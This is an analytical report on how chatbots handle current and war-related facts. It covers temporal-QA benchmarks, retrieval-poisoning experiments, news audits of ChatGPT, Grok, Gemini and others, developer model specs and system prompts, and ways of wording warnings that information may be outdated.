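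Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, reached a different conclusion using RT-QA, a test of 320 questions in Chinese on topics such as weather, share prices and museum programmes. Each question comes with a small program that fetches the correct answer from an official website during the test. Over six days in January 2026, the best of eight models averaged 46.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attributed 45 per cent of the more than 7,000 failures they analysed to poor information gathering, such as reading the search engine's snippets without opening the page.

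The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. RT-QA tests models on figures that often appear on only one website that day, so the main difficulty is finding the page. Its models also shared a third-party search tool, whereas GPT-5.4 scored best with OpenAI's own. A question about a well-covered war is more like those Hu and colleagues used, because hundreds of pages discuss it and the difficulty is choosing among them.

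Problems with dates accounted for 20 per cent of failures on RT-QA, and some models found a past date during their search and then treated it as the present. One question asked which exhibitions were starting "this month" at the museum in the city where an institute had opened on 28 October 2025. The model correctly identified the city as Shenzhen but searched for exhibitions in October 2025, although its instructions gave the date as 14 January 2026. A model asked whether Israel is complying with the order on Rafah could make the same mistake by looking up the order, seeing that it dates from May 2024, and describing the situation that month as current.

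### What the tested remedies recovered

**Stating today's date.** Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B with different instructions. Its accuracy was 16.0 per cent with the original prompt and 24.6 per cent when the prompt stressed that the question was about the present. Accuracy rose to 28.2 per cent when the model also had to convert phrases such as "yesterday" into dates, and to 30.6 per cent after a warning not to confuse dates it had found with today's date.

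They also claim that a stricter version of the warning fixed the confusion about dates, but the evidence for this is weaker. Accuracy on the affected questions was 40.2 per cent without the warning on 15 January and 40.4 per cent with it on 20 January.

Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old answer stopped applying. For each reversal, they gave every model an old document twice, first with a question date before the change and then with one after it. A model that used the dates perfectly would have switched answers all 50 times. Qwen2.5-72B switched 6 times and Llama-3.1-70B 7 times. When the prompt also stated when the old answer had stopped applying, both models switched between 47 and 50 times. Two smaller models improved much less.

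Dates alone gave a poor result partly because they don't show whether a claim has been superseded. If a document is from 2015 and the question is from 2025, the dates don't show that the advice was withdrawn in 2019. Similarly, an article from May 2026 stating that the ICJ has never held a state responsible for committing genocide looks as reliable in December as it did in June. A model needs another source to learn about the judgment of 19 November, such as a label reading "superseded on 19 November 2026".

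Ahmed and colleagues also built a program that reorders search results before the model reads them, giving equal weight to a page's relevance and its date. With correct dates, it reduced the share of poisoned answers from Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in medicine and law, but 53 to 61 per cent of answers were still poisoned. The improvement nearly disappeared without dates, and the program never selected the up-to-date document when the dates were wrong.

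Wrong dates are common enough on the web to matter, since publishers can change the date on a page without changing what it claims. Hu and colleagues included such pages in a second experiment, in which models answered from a fixed set of documents and could not search. One of their examples concerns the record for most Album of the Year awards:

- An outdated page reports a tie between Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, which ended in February 2024.
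- A newer page on a slightly different question names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists.
- A copy of the outdated page carries a date in 2026.
- An invented page gives the record to John Hanes.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 70.8 per cent when it saw only the correct pages.

| Misleading pages added | No remedy | Ranked by date and relevance | Filtered by the model |
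|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated only | 64.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Outdated and off-topic | 55.6% | 54.9% | 52.8% |
| Also re-dated and invented, with sources visible | 43.1% | 40.3% | 57.6% |
| The same, with sources hidden | 34.0% | 33.3% | 43.1% |

Ranking recovered none of the loss. In the filtering version, the model first decided which pages answered the exact question, were reliable and were still correct at the relevant time. This recovered about half of the loss when sources were visible, and Qwen3.8-27B improved by a similar amount. Filtering did little or nothing when the misleading pages were only outdated or off-topic.

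The prompt may have worsened results in the harder conditions. It told the models that the documents conflicted because the fact had changed over time, and that they should look for the latest value that still held. That guidance doesn't fit cases where a page is off-topic or invented.

### Why the newest page can be the wrong one

Many tests of changing knowledge use facts such as who a country's prime minister is. A country usually has one prime minister at a time, so an accurate new page replaces an old one. Hu and colleagues examined two earlier tests and found that nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest page.

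The newest page about a contested claim in a war is often a statement by one of the parties. A model that relied on the newest page might report the ICJ's finding against Myanmar as open again because Myanmar's government rejected the judgment within a day. It might also treat South Africa's dossier of August 2026 as a ruling because the dossier is newer than the three orders against Israel.

Models may be inclined to make this mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two equally relevant passages was better, then added an old date to the chosen passage and a recent one to the other. The invented dates reversed up to 25 per cent of the choices on average. Seven models that ranked longer lists also moved passages with newer dates up, although the larger models did so less. All of these models are now old. These results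 seem to conflict with those of Ahmed and colleagues, whose models hardly reacted to dates, but the tasks were different. A recent date can lead a model to prefer one page over another without helping it work out whether an old page still applies.

Models' answers also depend on where a page comes from. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates on correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web domains of correct and deliberately misleading pages. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given conflicting claims tend to favour governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The comparison did not include courts. Some reliance on sources is sensible, and this ranking is reasonable for a question about tax rates, but in Velmora it would favour the government that fired the missile.

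A better method is to ask first who has the power to decide the claim. If a court or another body does, the model should find the latest decision and the stage of the case, then check for an appeal, a revision or a later order. It should report the parties' statements as their positions. A question such as who holds a town doesn't need a ruling, and the newest reliable report should come first.

Dates still matter when the same court has ruled twice. The ICJ's February 2024 judgment in Ukraine's case takes priority over what people had inferred from its 2022 order. A party's filing can also change the status of a claim if the rules give it that effect. Russia's appeal suspended the ICAO Council's decision on MH17 but did not affect the European Court's final judgment. A model that ranked pages only by date, or only by the importance of the institution, would get one of these cases wrong.

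A body also has authority only on the questions it decided. Most people would rank the ICJ above a Dutch district court, but only the Dutch court ruled on whether Girkin and his co-defendants were guilty of murder. No court has ruled on who was responsible for the explosion at al-Ahli, so a model has to compare the investigators' evidence, and the most recent investigation is not necessarily the best.

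None of these studies tested this kind of ranking on claims about a war. The filtering experiment comes closest, because the model had to judge whether each page was reliable and still applied. But its re-dated and invented pages came from made-up websites whose names made it nearly obvious that they were fake, a clue that a foreign ministry's website would not give.

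## How deployed chatbots have handled breaking war news

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours WIRED, an American technology magazine, asked four chatbots about it. All four could search the web, and major news organisations had already reported the raid, but two denied that it had happened.

- ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation.
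- Perplexity, a search product built on language models, rejected "the premise of your question" and stated that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025".
- Claude stated its training cutoff, then searched the web and found the news.
- Gemini answered correctly.

### Why two chatbots denied Maduro's capture

WIRED described the denials as "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes language models on their own as "inevitably stuck in the past".

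The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed search routing, the automatic decision about whether to look something up or answer from stored knowledge. It called the failure a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose when to search.

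The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's stored answer was wrong, and the routing explains why ChatGPT gave that answer instead of searching. Claude had a cutoff too, but it searched. The Tow Center also claims that the routing is inconsistent, but one question asked on two dates isn't enough evidence for that. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED did and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. If he was right, the routing may have been wrong every time until the patch. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies don't disclose how their routing works.

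A Perplexity spokesperson gave WIRED a different account, saying that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on it and may have answered from old data. If that is accurate, it is a bad sign for war reporting, because true news of an extraordinary event can look like a hoax in its first hours.

None of these accounts explains the tone of the denials. A model that lacks a fact has no grounds for calling reports of it misinformation. The Tow Center worries that people who read such an answer will conclude that someone has manipulated them, even though they had the news right.

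### Grok during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025

Most audits of chatbots use questions that researchers wrote. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users on the social network X, so researchers can also read what it told ordinary people during a war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, just after the war began. A GPT-4.1 model flagged nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict. Almost half dealt with misinformation and verification, such as whether a video was real.

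The error rate comes from a much smaller sample. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which its uploader presented as real, reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before X attached a community note (a correction written by users) to the post, 31 per cent of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure is 34 per cent if it includes replies that accepted the damage as real but placed it at another airport.

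Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the airport damage within the same minute. In some replies, it attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on the airport on 4 May. In others, it said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the video's only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Grok began citing the community note within a minute of the earliest screenshot that shows the note, and it used the note to reject the video in 67 replies, although it still sometimes called the footage real. When users asked about another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate war reporting from outlets such as CBS News and CNN as grounds for accepting it.

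The 31 per cent figure applies to one video, not to all 130,000 posts. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent, and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

### The same question before and after a fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether a published correction changes what chatbots answer. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before their article came out and again afterwards. Because a finding about the same event was published between the two rounds, the trial is useful for studying the gap between when an event happens and when a finding about it is published.

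In five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Each is an entry in a list, and a single entry can cover up to four models. Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked, so the 39 can't be turned into an error rate.

At least seven of the first 33 entries concern wars. ChatGPT accepted a video game clip as footage of Israel's missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series as footage of an Israeli soldier. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Grok also misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv.

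Chatbots corrected some of their errors after Full Fact published its articles on the claims. Three models had accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and only Grok is listed as repeating the mistake afterwards. Grok cited Full Fact's article when it corrected itself about an AI-generated image of burning ambulances in London, and a Gemini model did the same with a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed both before and after publication that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

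Some of these answers may have improved by chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently the second time, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims without a new article. The answers that cite Full Fact's articles are better evidence that the articles caused the improvement.

### False stories that governments spread

Chatbots did better in a test of false stories backed by Russia, China and Iran. NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They chose 15 stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?" In mid-July, NewsGuard staff entered the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. The chatbots debunked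 the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

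NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, and counted a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots, which failed if they didn't challenge the false story, failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time.

These results are encouraging, but many of the stories were weeks or months old by July, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections. In October NewsGuard tested a newer fake video that accused a Texas politician of sexual misconduct and showed signs of a Russian campaign. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that the same tools cited fact-checkers after they had widely debunked the video. Microsoft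 explained that reliable information had been scarce at first. That is probably true, but reliable information is also normally scarce in the first hours after an airstrike.

NPR and NewsGuard asked all their questions in English. NPR cites a *Nature* study that found models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese. Someone who asks about a war in one side's language may therefore get a different account.

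### Larger audits of news answers

The biggest audits cover news in general, not only wars. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers (EBU, 2025). Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

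In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, published a larger study of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30 per cent of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was lowest for ChatGPT, at 9 per cent, and highest for Grok, at 43 per cent, with Claude at 41 per cent. An answer from Grok about tensions with Iran stated that US assessments had found no effective Iranian navy, air force or advanced air defences still operating. Public reporting had described them as degraded, not destroyed.

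Forum AI calls its answers "expert-judged", but AI judges graded them. The company had tuned those judges to agree with a panel of experts 86 per cent of the time, which leaves room for many wrong grades. The widely reported 90 per cent failure rate for election answers also counts political bias and poor sources as failures, along with factual errors.

In the same study, 35 per cent of foreign-policy answers cited at least one state-controlled outlet. Iran's state media are a reasonable source for what Iran's government claims, but it is a mistake for an answer to treat a state-controlled outlet as neutral. NPR found that chatbots mostly cited such outlets at about the same rate as search engines linked to them, though Claude cited them more often in answers that failed to debunk a falsehood.

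*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better scores. Over two weeks in February 2026, six models answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the errors to finding no suitable page or relying on the wrong one, which resembles the result of the Chinese RT-QA test. Accuracy in Hindi averaged only 79.3 per cent, at least nine points lower than in any other language, and the models often answered Hindi questions from English pages.

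Accuracy fell sharply when Suzgun and colleagues slipped one false detail into a question. Grok 4 still answered 70 per cent correctly, but GPT-5 answered only 19 per cent correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55 per cent of the time. Chatbots handled the monastery question well, but that story was entirely false, whereas the researchers changed one small detail in a true story. A chatbot may reject a well-known lie about a war and still accept a question with a wrong date or name.

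The headline figures differ partly because the audits count different things. The last row of the table comes from a test of seven chatbots that Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit, ran in October 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes the test.

| Audit | Subject | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
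|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News | Any significant issue, including sourcing | 45% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | News and consumer topics | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | State-backed false stories | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Same-day BBC news | Wrong multiple-choice answer | About 12% |
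| IFPG, October 2026 | US elections | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

### The companies' objections

Google complained that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models" through a developer channel. The complaint about outdated models is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models were from the older 2.5 generation. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in nine of the 39 entries, belonged to what Full Fact describes as Google's most recent generation. Google also said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the site "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were available to find, so the results can't show what a user would have read on the first day.

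OpenAI and Google both objected to testing through an API, the channel for software developers. An API answer can lack the instructions, search settings and safeguards of the consumer product. Anthropic raised the same point about IFPG's election test, and IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and website answers internally and found them similar. This is some evidence against the objection, but it covers only one chatbot and comes from the organisation being criticised. At least some of the models in Full Fact's trial had working search, since they cited newly published articles. Audits of consumer products also find many errors. WIRED questioned chatbots as an ordinary user would, and DFRLab studied answers that real users had received.

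OpenAI's other objection is more substantial, because Full Fact gave the models links to social media posts instead of the images or videos, and a model that can't open a link hasn't seen the picture. Some of the errors may therefore be poor evidence of how well chatbots recognise fakes. They still matter, because a model that can't see a video should say so. ChatGPT instead identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as a residential fire on a named street in Tel Aviv, and supplied a broadcaster and a date.

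Google also told NPR that the propaganda questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, which is a good reason not to treat a one-in-four failure rate as typical of all conversations. But such questions may be common during a war. X users asked Grok about one fake airport video hundreds of times.

### Three kinds of error

The wrong answers in these audits fall mostly into three kinds, and a training cutoff explains some of them much better than others.

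| Error | Example | What a cutoff can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a real event | ChatGPT on Maduro's capture | Why the model had no record of the event, but not why it denied it or didn't search |
| Affirming a false event | Grok on the wrecked airport | Very little |
| Repeating a superseded account | DeepSeek on Britain's prime minister | Why the stored answer was old, but not why the chatbot failed to update it |

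A more recent cutoff would do little to stop a model from misjudging footage, because a model trained yesterday could still accept a fake video made today. The Saudi fire that Grok placed in Tel Aviv happened in 2022, two years before Grok 4's stated cutoff. The cutoff also doesn't explain Grok's contradictory replies about the airport, because it didn't change between replies.

Outdated answers are the chatbot errors most consistent with a training cutoff. Tech.co's *Study* reports that in an earlier BBC test, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots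 usually answered correctly, but DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

Even here, the cutoff doesn't fully explain the errors. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. A fixed cutoff can't make an answer change from day to day. The changes more likely came from differences in what the chatbots looked up, or from the randomness with which models choose their words.

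A single answer can also contain more than one kind of error. Perplexity correctly stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025" but used this to deny what had happened since.

Superseded accounts may be the most serious of the three problems in war reporting, and these audits reveal the least about them. The audits' clearest examples concern office-holders and official statistics. None reports how often chatbots repeat the first account of an attack months after investigators have revised it, or describe a court's interim order as though no judgment had followed. A test built on same-day news can't detect these errors because it uses that day's article as the correct answer. A chatbot that repeated the first headlines about al-Ahli hospital could have scored well that evening.

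### How far the results reach, and how fast they age

An audit can show what a chatbot answered on a certain date, and so what a user might have received, but rarely why it gave that answer, because researchers can't see the routing decision or most of the developer's instructions. The Tow Center could see that ChatGPT had searched on 5 January, but not what had changed since 3 January.

An audit also cannot measure how often chatbots are wrong across all use, because the researchers choose the questions. In the autumn of 2026, IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of answers to questions from American voters. Forum AI found at least one error in almost 40 per cent of election answers from eight models. The news agency AFP, which publicised Forum AI's figure, gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots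 sobre las elecciones* (2026). A gap this wide probably comes more from differences in the questions and scoring than from differences between the chatbots.

Error rates also don't show what people end up believing. In a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, people who researched political issues with a chatbot became better informed, by about as much as people who used web search. The study covered one country during one election, and people following a war may react differently.

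All these numbers go out of date quickly. On questions about the BBC's own news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in the broadcasters' joint study later that year, according to ASIS International. In NewsGuard's regular test of leading chatbots, the share of answers with false claims rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The two tests measure different things, so chatbots may have become better at one and worse at the other. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both tests.

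An audit can also change the answers it measured. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google told NPR it had already updated some of its responses. Someone who repeats those questions today may find no errors, but still won't know whether the companies fixed the underlying problem or only the examples journalists sent them.

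## How a model should say that its picture may be outdated

Even a chatbot that can search sometimes answers from stored knowledge, and the reader usually can't tell when it does. A good answer about a war has to show how old its information is without making all of it look doubtful.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It introduced the current edition, dated 29 October 2026 and organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have, and it also publishes system prompts for Claude's apps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

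OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same thing from their models on uncertainty. One of OpenAI's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Neither principle helps much when an answer is outdated, because the model is often still fully confident in it. OpenAI came closer to addressing the problem in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

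It also matters how easily a model can set aside the rule to express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from root rules, which nobody can override, through instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, down to guidelines, which a model may set aside because of context alone. A list in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that "Express uncertainty" was once only a guideline, while objectivity was a default that a user had to override explicitly. A model could therefore drop a warning that its information might be outdated because the user seemed to be in a hurry, even though an undated answer about who holds a town can mislead a reader as badly as a slanted one.

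In a prompt published in 2025, Anthropic told Claude to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff if it couldn't search. In an earlier prompt, it also told Claude who the US president was. The programmer Simon Willison explains that without this reminder, Claude would deny that Donald Trump was president, because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the reminder for Claude Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

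The prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a newer fact of this kind, an export-control suspension that lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. According to Daily News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 System Prompt Details Post-Cutoff Export Control Suspension*, Claude should confirm the suspension neutrally and point users to Anthropic's statement, or suggest checking for newer information if it can search. Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 1 July, according to its *Release notes*. But developers can't add facts by hand fast enough to keep up with a war, and a rule about events after the cutoff doesn't cover new findings about events before it.

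Both companies encourage models to search. An unofficial comparison by elvec1o, in *Claude Opus 4.7*, shows that Anthropic's April 2026 prompt gives the current date and opens its behaviour instructions with a new "search_first" section. *Claude Opus 4.7 Prompt Tweaks Boost Safety and Tool Use* adds that Claude should try its tools before asking the user for missing information. The search instruction probably matters more than the date, since a date in the system prompt did little to help most models in Phan and Nguyen's tests.

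OpenAI's default on contested topics is objectivity. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company removed most of its detailed style guidance in October but kept this rule. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not assume they want one. Mowshowitz quotes an example from the Spec in which a self-described Democrat asks about the US Supreme Court's decision on deference to federal agencies. In the good answer, the model searches, states what the decision does, and then gives the views of supporters and critics.

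That pattern is sound for reporting a ruling on a war, because the model states the decision as fact and attributes only the opinions about it. But the sample answer has no date, and nobody in the example doubts the Court's power to rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would involve a government that rejects the court, as Russia did with the European Court's judgment on MH17.

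Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be balanced where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. *Claude Opus 4.7 Prompt Tweaks* reports that Claude may also refuse to give a bare yes or no on a controversy and explain why. A model could easily misapply that permission to a question such as whether the ICJ has ruled on a case, which has a yes or no answer even if the war is controversial.

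xAI and Google have taken different approaches to the cutoff. When xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, they included a line telling the model that its knowledge was continuously updated and had no strict cutoff, although the company's documentation gave a cutoff of November 2024. The line is defensible as a description of a chatbot with search, but it gives the model a reason not to warn anyone. Google's guidance for developers using Gemini 3 includes sample instructions that state the model's cutoff and remind it what year it is.

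Outsiders can read only part of these rules. Anthropic says on its *System prompts* page that it publishes one version of the prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions for chats with search. Willison notes that the descriptions of Claude's tools are also missing. Instructions on when to search are most likely to be in those unpublished texts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition.

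### How readers respond to a warning

A useful warning makes readers rely less on wrong answers without making them distrust right ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right, apparently because they relied less on the wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

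This difference matters to the common objection that hedging makes established facts look unsettled. "It is unclear whether the ICJ has found a state responsible for genocide" suggests that lawyers disagree about what the judges decided, whereas "My information ends in June 2026" shows that the gap is in the model's knowledge. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that readers notice whose uncertainty it is, though the study did not test this exact contrast.

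Precise warnings also seem to reduce trust less than vague ones. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who learned that a figure was uncertain trusted it only slightly less, and the loss came mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments did not test as-of dates, but such a date is at least as definite as a range.

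Another approach is to match the wording to the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. People judged the answers more accurately once the explanations reflected the model's own confidence. This would do little for outdated answers, because the model would still write "I'm certain" about many claims that had since changed.

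Critics of warnings also argue that people stop reading warnings they see all the time. OpenAI seems to share the concern, since it promoted an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 partly by promising fewer unnecessary caveats. But using warnings sparingly is also risky. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people then judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. A chatbot's users may likewise assume that it has checked any claim it doesn't warn about.

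None of these studies gave people outdated answers about a war. Someone deciding whether to leave a city may read a warning more carefully than a volunteer in an online experiment, or may skip it to get to the answer.

### Ways to word the answer

The simplest option is to put the same sentence under every answer, such as "My information may be out of date." This doesn't require identifying which answers have changed. But the reader gets the same warning about the 2007 Srebrenica judgment as about last month's front line, and isn't told what to check.

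Adding the model's cutoff to the disclaimer helps only if the model gets the date right. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and argues that this must be wrong for such a new model. The report is unconfirmed, but several models in Pęzik and colleagues' tests made the same kind of mistake.

Dating the claim itself is better. "The rebels held Velmora in June 2025" stays true after the government captures the town, unlike "the rebels hold Velmora". Even a very short answer can include a date. If someone insists on a yes or no about whether a court has ruled, the model can say "not as of June 2026".

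But a false claim, such as that the rebels hit the station, is still false with a date attached. For such a claim, the model has to say who made it and how far any investigation had got. The table gives answers from a model whose knowledge ends in June 2025.

| Question | Answer that goes wrong | Answer that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds Velmora? | The rebels hold it. | The rebels held it in June 2025. |
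| Who hit the station? | The rebels did. | The government blamed a misfired rebel rocket. By June 2025 I knew of no independent investigation that had confirmed this. |
| Was the strike lawful? | Lawyers dispute it. | I knew of no court ruling on it by June 2025. |

Naming the body handling a case and the stage it has reached also keeps readers from mistaking an interim order for a verdict, though it makes the answer longer. The answer also needs the date of the model's information, because the case may have moved to a later stage since then.

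If a court or an investigator has scheduled the next step, the answer can include that too. A model whose knowledge of Ukraine's case stops in December 2025 could report that, as of that month, Ukraine's Reply was due on 7 December 2026. The Court has since moved the deadline, but the statement would still be true, and the reader would know which filing to look for. This works mainly for courts and official inquiries, because military advances have no public schedule.

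A model that can search should do so before answering, and warn users only about what it couldn't confirm. If the search works, this is better than any of these wordings. It also answers the objection that a warning leaves users to do the checking that the product should do. The Tow Center called ChatGPT's failure to search for information about Maduro a product defect, and telling users to check the news would not have fixed it.

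If a chatbot can't search, the company that set it up bears some of the responsibility. OpenAI tells developers that its models differ in their knowledge of current events, and advises them on how to supply what a model is missing. A newspaper that puts a chatbot without search on its website has chosen to leave the checking to its readers.

The last option is to decline to answer. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a model should decline if its answer is probably wrong. But it can often avoid being wrong by stating the date its answer applies to, because the answer can be true of that date even if the situation has since changed. Declining every question about recent news, as Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly did in Pęzik and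 colleagues' tests, also withholds background that the model could give correctly.

Declining makes most sense when someone may act on the answer at once. If a person in a war zone asks whether the road to Velmora is safe tonight, a model without search should say it doesn't know. Last year's answer could put them in danger, even if the model said when the information was from.

### How fast a claim goes out of date

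How prominent the warning should be depends on how often claims of that kind change and how long ago the model's knowledge ends. Suppose changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of no change in *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), so the chance of at least one change is:

1 − e^(−*rt*)

The rates in this table are invented.

| Claim | Changes a year (*r*) | After one month | After one year | After three years |
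|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a front-line town | 2 | 15% | 86% | Over 99% |
| Who carried out an attack still under investigation | 0.5 | 4% | 39% | 78% |
| What a final judgment decided | 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

After a year, a warning would be justified nearly nine times in ten for the town and one time in ten for the judgment. Even one in ten is probably too high for ICJ judgments, which are hard to reopen. If both claims carried the same disclaimer, readers would learn to ignore it.

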